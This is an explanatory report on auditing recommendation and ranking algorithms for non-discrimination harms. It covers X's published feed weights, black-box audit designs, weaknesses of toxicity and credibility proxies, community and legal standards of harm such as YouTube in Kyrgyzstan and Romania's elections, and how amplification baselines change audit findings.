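# Auditing recommendation and ranking algorithms for manipulation and harms that do not involve protected groups

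## How recommenders work and what an audit is

A recommender selects and orders items for a user who has not asked for a specific one. TikTok's For You feed, YouTube's suggested videos and Spotify's daily playlists come from recommenders. A ranker is a system, or one stage of a larger system, that puts candidate items in order. Search engines rank web pages, and online shops rank products. Few people scroll far down a list, so the order decides much of what they see.

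Researchers, journalists and regulators audit these systems. An audit is a planned test of a deployed system's outputs against a stated standard. Many audits look for discrimination, meaning that a system treats people worse because of race, sex or another legally protected trait. But many complaints about feeds and rankings don't involve these traits. Critics say that a feed favours one political party, rewards hostility or keeps showing videos about depression to someone who lingered over a few, or that a shop ranks its own products first. These complaints are harder to test, for reasons that are easier to explain using a real system.

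### One feed, step by step

On 31 March 2023, Twitter (now X) published much of the code behind its For You feed. In a blog post about the release, Twitter described the feed's task as cutting roughly 500 million posts a day down to the handful that one person sees.

In the first stage, the system gathers about 1,500 candidate posts for each request from a pool of hundreds of millions. On average, half come from accounts the user follows and half from accounts the user doesn't follow. Among followed accounts, the system favours authors the user seems likely to interact with. It finds posts from other accounts in two main ways. It looks at recent reactions by people the user follows or people who share the user's tastes, and it uses numerical summaries of interests, including a map of about 145,000 overlapping communities of users.

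A logistic regression, a statistical model that takes little compute, makes a first cut. Twitter's post puts this cut before the 1,500 candidates are selected, while *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) puts it afterwards. X's code repository lists the model as part of the search index, which fits Twitter's order better. The scoring works the same way in either case.

Next comes the expensive stage. A neural network with about 48 million parameters takes in thousands of features and produces ten probabilities for each candidate: that this user will like the post, repost it, reply to it and so on. Such reactions, recorded after the fact, are what platforms call engagement. The system multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results:

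S = Σ w_k p_k

Here p_k is the predicted probability of reaction k, and w_k is the weight the company gave that reaction. The post with the highest S goes to the top. Filters then remove some posts and spread out others, and a last step adds advertisements. In 2023 the whole process ran about 5 billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds each time.

A model predicts the probabilities from past behaviour. Li and Gao point out that the weights reflect the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. The platform can change them at any time. In the 2023 version they reconstruct, a reply has a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. By August 2026 X had cut the reply weight to 5.0 and left the other two unchanged.

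Suppose two hypothetical posts compete for a place in the same user's feed. Post A tends to get replies, while post B tends to get likes and shares.

| Post | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.255 |

At the old weight, A scores 13.5 × 0.02 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.33 and narrowly beats B. At the new weight, A loses more than half its score while B loses little, so B wins comfortably. With the same posts and the same user, the order flips when the reply weight falls below about 11.3.

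Li and Gao give some reason to doubt that the weights are what needs fixing. They rebuilt the 2023 system around a collection of posts from the 2024 US election and simulated how posts would spread under different scoring rules. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for posts linking to low-credibility sites and 46.4% for posts linking to high-credibility ones, so a heavy reply weight should hold the low-credibility posts back. But changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure (what appears in front of users), and sometimes widened it. A rule that marks a post down until its predicted replies and quotes pass a threshold did narrow the gap. Li and Gao explain that when a score is a sum, enough likes can always make up for missing replies. These results come from a simulation, though, and it treats every reply as a thoughtful response,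 which probably overstates the quality of replies under political posts.

### Weights that keep moving

Twitter had to publish the weights separately from its 2023 code because platforms adjust such numbers too often to keep them in the code, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* No major social network had published its weights before. A reply was worth 27 reposts in the first version and 13.5 in a revision soon after, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The engineers said the original figures were left over from the time of Jack Dorsey, a former chief executive, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

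In January 2026 X published its recommender a second time, under the name of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm*, a model derived from the Grok language model now made the predictions, and the final score was still a weighted combination. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Musk promised a new release every four weeks. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted at the time that the weights appeared to be missing.

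They arrived on 13 August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), went through the new configuration file:

| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send by direct message | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
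| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

X's formula multiplies each weight by the probability that one particular viewer will react in that way, and it never counts reactions that other people have already made. Readers soon divided the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code to correct this. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they need a large weight to affect the score noticeably. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.05 to the score and the possible report subtracts about 0.023.

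The reply weight of 5.0 also doesn't apply to every reply. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walkthrough of the same code, describes a bonus that raises the weight to 20 for original posts when the author and the reader follow each other, and a multiplier of 0.75 on posts from strangers. If post A qualifies for the bonus and post B comes from a stranger, A scores 0.46 and B about 0.19, so A ranks first again.

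The weights and the list of things the system predicts have kept changing since, so an audit of this feed covers only a particular few weeks of it. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, traced the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in a release after 24 November, and found the like weight at 0.708. In 2023 Narayanan welcomed the fact that the system apparently did not predict how long a user would pause over a post, because optimising for pauses promotes material that people cannot help staring at. The August 2026 file includes a small weight for each second of predicted viewing. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was building models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading.

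### What outsiders can see

X is unusually open, but its published code reveals little about its effects. Narayanan's main objection in 2023 was that Twitter had released neither the trained models nor the data behind them, so outsiders could not work out why the feed promoted one post and buried another. A post's score also does not show how many people will see it. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, but Narayanan warned that their reach might have grown by less or more than that, depending on how users reacted.

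The August 2026 release goes further by letting outsiders run the ranker themselves, according to a TechCrunch interview with Keith Coleman, X's head of product, excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. But the data supplied for experiments is synthetic, so running the ranker on it cannot show what real users received. It is also unclear whether the live system runs the published code. In July, Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to check, as TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported.

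Outsiders have only black-box access to most platforms, meaning they can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its code, data or logs. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* that personalised feeds are especially hard to test this way. An auditor can test a simple classifier by giving it a fixed set of inputs and recording the outputs, but a feed responds to a user's whole history, which depends on what the feed offered earlier. AlgorithmWatch observed in *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (2022) that nobody can run exactly the same experiment twice.

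### Where audits came from

Audits were in use before recommendation feeds existed. Fair-housing investigators in the United States sent pairs of testers, one Black and one white, with matching finances, to ask about the same flat. Economists similarly sent employers job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, applied the idea to software and set out five designs for testing internet platforms. Its subtitle refers to detecting discrimination, but its opening example involves no protected group. American Airlines had arranged for its own flights to appear first in SABRE, a reservation system it ran and travel agents used to book flights on many carriers.

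In *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), Jack Bandy reviewed 62 audits and divided the problems they looked for into four classes. Discrimination covers worse treatment or outcomes for some groups of people. Distortion covers media that misrepresents or hides an underlying reality, such as search results that lean towards one party. Exploitation covers improper use of other people's content or personal data, and misjudgement covers wrong predictions or classifications. Most complaints about feeds would fall under distortion, which assumes there is an undistorted picture to compare the feed with. Compulsive use doesn't clearly fit any of the four classes.

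Auditors now work with some version of these designs:

- An auditor reads the source code and settings, where a platform has disclosed them.
- The platform itself assigns users at random to different versions of a feed and compares the results, which gives the strongest evidence about causes but happens only when the company agrees.
- Researchers recruit real users and record or alter their feeds, often through a browser extension.
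- Users download their own records, as European data-protection law allows, and donate them.
- A program collects search results or recommendations in bulk from a platform's pages.
- The auditor runs test accounts, also known as sock puppets, which follow a script about what to watch, like or follow.
- An AI agent runs each test account and decides how to react to each post in keeping with an assigned persona.
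- Ordinary users try variations of a post and compare notes, as happened in 2020 when they found that Twitter's image cropping kept Mitch McConnell in the picture and cut out Barack Obama.

### When no protected group is involved

In a discrimination audit the law has already done part of the design work. It names the traits, so the auditor knows whom to compare. Morosini and colleagues write the ideal comparison as

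Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

where Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts in a feed, s is a signal that the platform can see, and π is the account's way of behaving, which stays the same on both sides. Change the age on a profile from 25 to 55, leave the behaviour alone, and the average difference in Y is the platform's response to age.

Political leaning fits this design less well because a platform infers it largely from what people follow and like, so an auditor who changes the leaning usually changes the behaviour too. If the complaint is that a feed promotes hostile posts or that a shop favours its own-brand batteries, there are no two kinds of user to compare. The auditor has to pick a baseline, meaning an alternative ordering to compare with the algorithm's output. A chronological feed is the usual choice, but no statute prescribes it, and a different baseline can give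 a different answer.

Discrimination law also offers a rough threshold for how large a disparity should cause concern. Guidelines that US employment regulators adopted in 1978 treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. An employer who hires 50% of the men who apply and 30% of the women has a ratio of 0.6, which is below the threshold. The rule is crude, and courts do not treat it as final, but it gives both sides a shared benchmark. Regulators have no equivalent figure for harms such as exposure to hostile content. Suppose an audit finds that 12% of the posts in an algorithmic feed are hostile, against 10% in a chronological one. With enough data the difference will be statistically significant, but there is no agreed threshold for deciding whether it is large enough to matter.

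The deepest disagreement is over whether a measured difference is a wrong. In 2021 Twitter published a randomised experiment on several million users. According to AlgorithmWatch, its algorithm favoured content from right-wing parties in six countries, with Germany the one exception. The measurement is about as good as audits get. People who think a feed should treat parties evenly will see a fault in the result, while people who think a feed should deliver what users respond to may see a system working as intended. More data from the same experiment would not change either view. Jonathan Stray, who studies recommenders at Berkeley, told AlgorithmWatch in 2022 that even with full access to a platform, it was not yet clear how an audit would work or what it would report. The EU's Digital Services Act nonetheless requires independent audits of very large platforms, which must also assess and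 reduce the systemic risks they create.

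## What counts as harm, and who decides

Audits usually aim to find a system's negative impacts on people's rights and interests, according to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of the advertising TikTok shows to minors. The auditor still has to say which impacts count and who decides that they are negative.

### Four kinds of harm

In November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a candidate with no campaign budget and almost no television presence, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. *Scrolling towards the ballot box* (Ex, van Eeden and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Dutch Rathenau Institute, describes a coordinated campaign to make him more visible. Organisers used Telegram channels to get thousands of Romanians to spread messages for him, and influencers made neutral-looking videos that hinted at him. His TikTok following grew by 2,500% in the month of the election. Georgescu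 denies being behind the campaign. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the election before the second round.

Someone who says that TikTok's recommender did harm here could mean any of these:

- People saw content that was bad in itself, such as undisclosed political advertising.
- The content changed the people who saw it, for instance by winning their votes.
- Romanians who never opened TikTok lost a fair election.
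- Rival candidates unfairly lost visibility.

The court made more than one of these claims. Ștefănescu reports in *Cine, ce vede?* ("Who sees what?") that the judges found the campaign had damaged voters' freedom to form an opinion, and that Georgescu's exposure had reduced his rivals' exposure in direct proportion. The evidence is strongest on the campaign itself. Ex and colleagues say it is difficult to determine whether the campaign changed the result. The claim about rivals holds only if people's total exposure to candidates stayed about the same, and follower counts don't measure that.

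Exposure often has little effect. Russian political advertisements targeted voters in swing states before the 2016 US election, but Ex and colleagues cite research that the ads had limited reach and mostly reached Republicans who would have voted for Donald Trump anyway. To learn about effects, an auditor has to collect evidence from people. Romania Insider's *Study* describes research for the Finnish fund Sitra that had two parts for this reason. Researchers ran virtual 18-to-24-year-olds on TikTok, Instagram and X to see what political content they would get, and separately gathered young people's descriptions of how online politics made them feel. Half of the young Romanians reported negative emotions, but the two results together don't establish that the recommendations caused those feelings.

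Loss of visibility requires different evidence from harmful content, because viewers may see nothing objectionable. In 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled for the privacy activist Danny Mekić, whose posts X had left out of other people's timelines without telling him why. An auditor who searched those timelines for harmful posts would not have found the problem he complained about.

### Measures that stand in for the harm

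Audits cover thousands of posts, so auditors usually rely on a measurable proxy, such as a toxicity score. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes two steps at which it can fail, first when researchers turn a broad concept, such as hostility, into an explicit definition, and then when they build an instrument to measure what they have defined.

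Both the definition of harm and the labelling were flawed in Perspective API, a free Google service that became the standard measure of online toxicity and closes at the end of 2026. Its makers defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. But hostile posts often hold people's attention, and in one experiment removing them from feeds made users spend less time there. The published definition also required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions for labelling the training data allowed either one to count as toxic.

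Perspective scores a text without information about who wrote it, whom it addresses, or what it replies to. As a result, it labels some replies to hate speech as hateful and misses hatred that relies on background knowledge. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress, where Perspective's best F1 score for detecting incivility was 0.33. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil) with recall (the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flags). If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.33 would mean that about two-thirds of the flagged tweets were civil and that the tool missed about two-thirds of the uncivil ones.

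The threshold for counting a comment as harmful also matters. *Digital Guardians* (2025) tested hate-speech detection on reader comments from German newspapers, and Perspective's F1 was 0.46, 0.38 or 0.04 depending on the threshold. The best result with GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, was 0.59. Google also retrained Perspective without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. An auditor who compared a feed in two different years could have mistaken such an update for an improvement in the feed.

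These errors are not random, so they cancel out less than random errors would when an auditor compares two feeds. *How AI Fails* (2025) ran another toxicity model on 10,000 texts in African American English and 10,000 in standard American English, and the average scores were 0.28 and 0.15, respectively. Unless the first sample really was that much more hostile, an auditor using this model would rate a feed as more toxic because it included more Black writers.

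Audits usually use the credibility of the source as a proxy for misinformation. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on Twitter, uses scores from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites on nine criteria. The ratings are stable over time and agree well with other ratings, but they don't cover posts without a link to a rated site, which are the majority. Li and Gao, who used lists of credible and dubious sites for their simulation of X, could label only about 2.2% of their records. They defend the method on practical grounds, because when a recommender first handles a post, nobody has yet checked whether its claim is true.

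People can also mislead with true stories. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) compared articles from the same reliable outlets and found that those popular with users who also shared fake news were significantly more likely to contain narratives found in misinformation. A source-based audit would count all of these articles as good information. Judging an outlet by a single article doesn't work either. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026), an automated system was given only one article from each of three low-credibility sites and rated two of the sites highly credible.

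Partisan labels have a similar weakness. Researchers often score an outlet by the politics of its audience and give every story that score. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Curation Bubbles* that people pick out stories that suit their politics from many sources, so outlet scores misdescribe individual stories, especially at outlets that look moderate. For example, if half of a newspaper's stories please the left and half please the right, its average score is neutral. A feed that shows only the stories that please the right will then look balanced to an auditor who uses outlet scores.

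### Rival standards

An auditor needs a standard to decide whether hostility is the right thing to measure, even if it can be measured perfectly. The main candidates are the platform's rules, expert judgement, the user's view, the views of an affected community, and the law.

A company can hardly object to an audit based on its own rules, but these rules differ between companies. In October 2025 a post told supporters of GreenLeft–Labour, a Dutch party, to vote for two candidates, which would have made their ballots invalid. Ex and colleagues write that the Dutch interior ministry reported the post to X and Meta. X replied that the post complied with its terms and left it up, while Meta removed it after five days. A recommender that promoted this post would have met X's standard and failed Meta's. A company can also pass an audit based on its own rules by relaxing them.

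Experts can apply one standard across platforms, though they may not agree on it. *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) draws on interviews with experts who stressed that there is no objective way to classify news sources. One recalled that Facebook had picked Breitbart, a hard-right American site, as a trustworthy source. The agreement between different sets of ratings partly answers this objection because it shows that raters apply similar criteria, but a critic can still reject those criteria.

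Users know better than anyone whether a video upset them or they wanted to see it, so some auditors compare feeds with what users say they value. But users can't judge posts they never saw, and some are happy with posts that are false. They also can't speak for other people whom a feed harms.

### When a community defines the harm

*Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026), an audit of YouTube, based its standard of harm on parents' worries in Kyrgyzstan. The audit built on about eight months of earlier fieldwork with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families in Bishkek. Parents feared that their children were losing the Kyrgyz language and blamed YouTube. The researchers had noted the language of 74 videos that children watched, and 70 were in Russian. After one family blocked popular Russian bloggers, the children watched almost everything in English.

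The team then ran test accounts from computers in Kyrgyzstan. Research assistants at a Bishkek university labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, because no available software could do it reliably.

The first experiment used 232 new accounts in Bishkek and 232 in Kochkor, a village where people rarely speak Russian, to record the top six videos on YouTube's homepage. Russian and Kyrgyz videos were about equally common in Bishkek, and Russian videos were slightly more common in Kochkor, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. So YouTube hardly adjusted to the local language, but it didn't show new users overwhelmingly Russian videos.

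The second experiment tested search with popular terms and their translations, so there were equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz queries. The odds of returning a Russian video were 1.51 times as high for terms that reflect children's interests as for adult terms. For example, if 40% of results for adult terms were Russian, about 50% of results for children's terms would be. For words spelled the same in both languages, such as "Minecraft", the odds of a Russian result were 4.8 times those of a Kyrgyz one.

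In the third, each account watched ten videos to establish a persona and then browsed for eight steps. Accounts that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian suggestions. Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz children's videos started with mostly Kyrgyz suggestions, but by the last step they were getting more videos in English and more with no words. Accounts that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults, as if a parent had used the phone before handing it to a child, kept getting mostly Kyrgyz suggestions throughout. Escher and colleagues therefore suggest that families share devices.

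The researchers argue that the results can't be explained by YouTube having more Russian videos. They point out that two channels alone offer over 1,300 hours of Kyrgyz children's content, and that if supply drove the results, English would dominate. This shows that YouTube had plenty of Kyrgyz videos to recommend, but it doesn't rule out that Russian videos are more popular with local children. The researchers accept that popularity may be part of the mechanism, but argue that explaining the effect would not justify it. Whether they are right depends on whose wishes count, because many of the children prefer Russian and their parents object.

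The audit also measured exposure, but the parents most fear a change in their children. The evidence of such a change comes from the fieldwork, where children sang and quoted lines from Russian videos. But some parents speak mostly Russian to their children at home, so how much YouTube contributed is unknown.

One community's standard of harm may not apply in another. The team tried the same design in Algeria, expecting to find that YouTube promoted French over local languages. YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, and the researchers could not interpret this result because they did not know what Algerians worried about.

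### When the law defines the harm

When Romania reran its election in May 2025, the digital-rights group ApTI checked recommenders against the law. Romanian law bans campaigning on election day and the day before. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to protect minors and counts threats to elections as a systemic risk. Ștefănescu reports what four volunteers recorded on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 28 April to 18 May, using new accounts on factory-reset phones. Three posed as adults and followed only the 11 candidates. The fourth posed as a 16-year-old boy and followed gaming and educational accounts. All four spent half an hour a day on each platform and didn't like, share or comment.

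The adult accounts received 3,676 posts from candidates and 3,348 from private individuals they did not follow. During both silence periods, political posts appeared at about the same rate as the day before. The teenager got no political posts on Facebook, but on TikTok they made up over 80% of his feed on 17 May, the day before the runoff. Across the platforms, 64 of the political posts he saw carried the legal label for political advertising.

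The finding about those labelled posts is the clearest, since the boy was too young to vote and had shown no interest in politics. The finding about the silence period is weaker because the law bans campaigning, while the volunteers counted political content in general. Of the 1,736 political posts the boy saw over the whole period, 774 neither supported nor opposed a candidate. It is also debatable whether a recommender that shows an old post is redistributing it in the legal sense.

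The report's claim that the algorithms favoured polarising messages also has a validity problem, because the report counts any post clearly for or against a candidate as polarised, even an ordinary call to vote for someone. The volunteers had no alternative feed for comparison, and they counted a post again each time it appeared. The counts also show little about votes. Nicușor Dan's account appeared most often, with 944 posts, and Dan won with 53.6% of the vote, according to Tech Policy Press' *TikTok, Telegram and Trust*. But the second most visible candidate, Victor Ponta, did not reach the runoff.

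Auditors who use the law as their standard don't have to invent one, but the law may be a poor standard. EPDE's *Romania*, from a network of election observers, calls the country's rules restrictive, outdated and badly enforced. Before the vote, EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, noted that the government had tightened some of these rules by emergency decree without public debate. The DSA's wording is so broad that even regulators struggle to apply it. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok in December 2024 over that year's Romanian election, and EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (February 2026) reported that the Commission had reached no conclusions on elections.

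### Three hard cases

Suppose a feed shows a video about recovering from an eating disorder to someone who has one. An auditor who sorts videos by topic may count it as harmful. *AutoLike* (2025), a study that used automated accounts to test TikTok, grouped hashtags about self-harm and about recovering from it under a single topic. That grouping makes sense for testing what a feed will recommend, but not for judging whether the feed hurts anyone. The recovery video could encourage one patient and draw another back into thinking about food. Clinicians are better able than a classifier to judge which is more likely. The patient's own view matters too, though the illness may affect what the patient wants to watch. An auditor who has only the feed should report how many such videos appeared without calling them harmful.

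A different difficulty arises when a feed shows a grieving adult one sad video after another. No rule forbids the videos, no expert would call them bad content, and some people find comfort in them. The user's own view seems the best standard, though it may change from one week to the next. Auditors can use a test account to check whether a feed keeps serving sad videos after a user asks it to stop, but not whether the videos make things worse for the user, because a test account doesn't grieve.

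A true news story can make people furious, for example a report that officials covered up a poisoned water supply. It passes a misinformation test because it comes from a credible outlet, but it may fail a toxicity test because it quotes angry residents. Readers may feel worse after reading it, yet the public is better off knowing. If an auditor defines harm as "content that makes people angry", good journalism will count against the feed. A narrower complaint would avoid this problem, for example that a feed consistently picks the most enraging of several accurate reports on the same event.

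### Can lawful content be a harm?

Some critics think audits of this kind are illegitimate from the start, because most of the content is legal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An audit needs a public standard, or it merely records the auditor's taste.
2. In a free society, only the law may set the standard for acceptable speech.
3. Lawful posts meet that standard, however many of them a feed contains.
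4. Choosing which lawful posts to show is itself protected speech.

It follows that an auditor has no business calling the recommendation of lawful posts a harm.

It is reasonable to ask auditors to publish their standard for harm and to criticize those who don't. But it is a mistake to equate judging speech with banning it. Auditors can measure a feed's bias without wanting to shut it down, just as critics can with a newspaper.

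The premise matters more once a regulator acts on the results. Ex and colleagues report that President Trump, Vice-President Vance and the Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives have attacked European platform rules as censorship. Ex and colleagues reply that the DSA deliberately leaves it to national law to say what people may post, and only makes platforms account for how they handle the risks. This describes the text fairly, but a platform under pressure to reduce "negative effects" may find it safest to demote lawful posts. *AutoLike* cites an American precedent from 2021, when Meta removed or demoted some posts about COVID-19 after pressure from the Biden administration.

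The third premise is the weakest, because lawfulness applies to individual posts, while many complaints concern how a platform distributes them. Around the Dutch election of 2025, journalists found more than 550 fake accounts posing as Dutch users, at least 225 of them run from Nigeria. They mostly reposted the opinions of real Dutch people. Ex and colleagues class this as interference, which they define as a foreign state using accounts in a coordinated way to make content more or less visible while deceiving people about who is behind it or how popular it is. Under this definition, the posts can be lawful because the harm lies in the deception. The definition is hard to apply, since accounts run from Nigeria don't prove that any state was involved. Ex and colleagues also warn that governments could abuse the label to discredit ordinary campaigns.

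The last premise has some support in American law. *AutoLike* describes a US appeals court ruling that treated TikTok's recommendation algorithm as the company's own "expressive product", which the First Amendment protects. But the court held that the algorithm was not covered by Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. If a feed is the company's own speech, the company has less reason to say that only its users are responsible for what the feed does.

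## Amplification and the baseline it is measured against

People who complain about how a platform distributes lawful posts often claim that its algorithm shows users more of something than they would otherwise have seen. Researchers call this extra exposure amplification. To measure it, an auditor has to choose a baseline for what users would have seen otherwise.

Let E_alg be the share of places that a kind of post takes in the algorithmic feed, and E_base its share under the baseline. Amplification is then

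A = (E_alg / E_base − 1) × 100%

An amplification of 0% means the two shares are equal, 100% means the algorithm has doubled the exposure, and −50% means it has halved it. Some auditors instead report the difference, E_alg − E_base, which can give a very different impression. Posts that go from 1% to 2% of a feed have an amplification of 100%, but the user sees only one more per hundred posts. Posts that go from 40% to 50% have an amplification of 25%, and the user sees ten more. The ratio is also undefined when the baseline feed contains no posts of that kind, which is common with rare content.

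Suppose posts about a strike take 120 of 1,000 places in an algorithmic feed and 100 of 1,000 in a chronological feed for the same users. They make up 150 of every 1,000 posts published by the accounts these users follow. Amplification is 120/100 − 1 = +20% against the chronological feed, but 120/150 − 1 = −20% against the pool of published posts. This could happen if most posts about the strike go up in the morning and the users open the app in the evening, when newer posts have pushed them down. The algorithm moves some of the morning posts back up, but not enough to match their share of published posts. Depending on the baseline, the employer could truthfully complain that the platform amplifies posts about the strike, or the union could truthfully complain that it suppresses them.

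### What each baseline takes for granted

The usual baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first and normally only those from accounts the user follows. This is also a ranking rule, although many people think of it as a feed with no algorithm, and it gives more space to accounts that post often. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed by making an account's visibility to its followers proportional to the number of posts it publishes. If a user follows only two accounts, one that posts 20 times a day and one that posts twice, the first fills 91% of the feed. Measured against this baseline, an algorithm that gave them equal space would "suppress" the busy account by 45% and "amplify" the quiet one by 450%.

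*What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2022) points out that chronological feeds also have no defence against spam, and that they make little sense as a baseline for Spotify or YouTube, where a list of every new upload would be useless. On Facebook, someone would first have to decide whether the feed includes posts from groups, or posts that friends have commented on. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compared two such rules, a newest-first stream of everyone's posts and a feed limited to followed accounts. With the followed-accounts feed, far more posts reached at least one person, but each reached fewer people. The totals for each creator were much the same, so an audit of posts is more sensitive to this choice than an audit of creators.

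Any baseline built on whom people follow has a deeper problem, because platforms influence that too. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich demonstrate this with a simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* (2023). They gave some of 100 otherwise identical accounts an arbitrary boost in the ranking, and gave each user a 5% chance of following any account they were shown. After 50 rounds, they compared the algorithm with a chronological feed and found no amplification, however large the boost. The favoured accounts had gained so many followers that the chronological feed now favoured them equally. If the boost shrank after those 50 rounds, the favoured accounts even appeared to be suppressed. Real people don't follow accounts at random, but an audit that uses this baseline will still miss advantages that accounts built up earlier.

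A platform can also withhold personalisation from a randomly chosen group of users. Auditors can then compare what this holdout group and other users actually saw over months or years. But members of the holdout group still see posts that other users found through the algorithm and then shared. Twitter's holdout group also still received personalised search results, notifications and suggestions of accounts to follow.

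Another option is to compare the feed with the pool of all eligible items. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, recorded the feeds of 463 volunteers through a browser extension and separately collected what the accounts they followed had published. For a group of accounts G among all the followed accounts F, they calculated

a(G) = ((shown_G / published_G) / (shown_F / published_F) − 1) × 100%

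If the feed displays 10% of all tweets from followed accounts but 15% of those from group G, G's amplification is 50%. Amplification was 162% for accounts that posted less than about 1.4 times a week and −22% for accounts that posted more than ten times a day.

Under this baseline, every published tweet is equally likely to be seen, regardless of its age, so someone who tweets 100 times a day would get 100 times the exposure of someone who tweets once. Bouchaud and colleagues pooled tweets over two weeks, although three-quarters of what the volunteers saw was less than 12 hours old. About 37% of the tweets in the volunteers' feeds came from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers didn't calculate amplification for these tweets because they saw no neutral baseline for them.

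Creators who suspect a shadow ban, meaning a hidden cut in their reach, often compare their views with their follower counts. Follower count is a poor baseline on TikTok because most views come through the For You feed. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested this measure on 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts and found that larger accounts got fewer views per follower. On the topic of Trump, an account with ten times as many followers would get only about 5.4 times as many views, so its views per follower would be 46% lower even without any penalty from TikTok. The median pro-Palestinian account was 3.6 times as large as the median pro-Israeli one, so comparing views per follower would make the pro-Palestinian side look suppressed. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared whole accounts, they found no significant gap in reach on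 any topic, though they had too few accounts to rule out small or moderate gaps.

### Politics on Twitter in 2020

The best-known measurement of amplification is still an experiment that Twitter published in 2021. When Twitter introduced its personalised feed in 2016, it kept 1% of users on a chronological one as a holdout group. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021; published in PNAS in 2022) compared this group with a random 4% who had the personalised feed. The groups contained 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts, according to The Conversation's *Twitter's algorithm favours the political right, a recent study finds*. Many were dormant, and just under 2 million in the holdout group were active daily.

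The researchers counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second. For each day, they counted the people in each group who saw at least one tweet from a given politician or party:

a = ((n_personalised + 1) / (4 × (n_holdout + 1)) − 1) × 100%

The 4 corrects for the difference in group size, and the added ones prevent division by zero.

They applied this to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from 1 April to 15 August 2020. All the major parties reached more people in the personalised feed, probably in part because it included tweets from accounts that users didn't follow. The researchers compared the largest mainstream party on each side and found the tilt to the right in every country except Germany. It was strongest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives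 and 43% for the Liberals, and in the United Kingdom, where it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

The results for American news depended on who rated the outlets. Under ratings from the company AllSides, the algorithm amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the right marginally more than the left. Under ratings from Ad Fontes Media, amplification was notably low for the partisan left, at 10.5%, and similar across most other categories.

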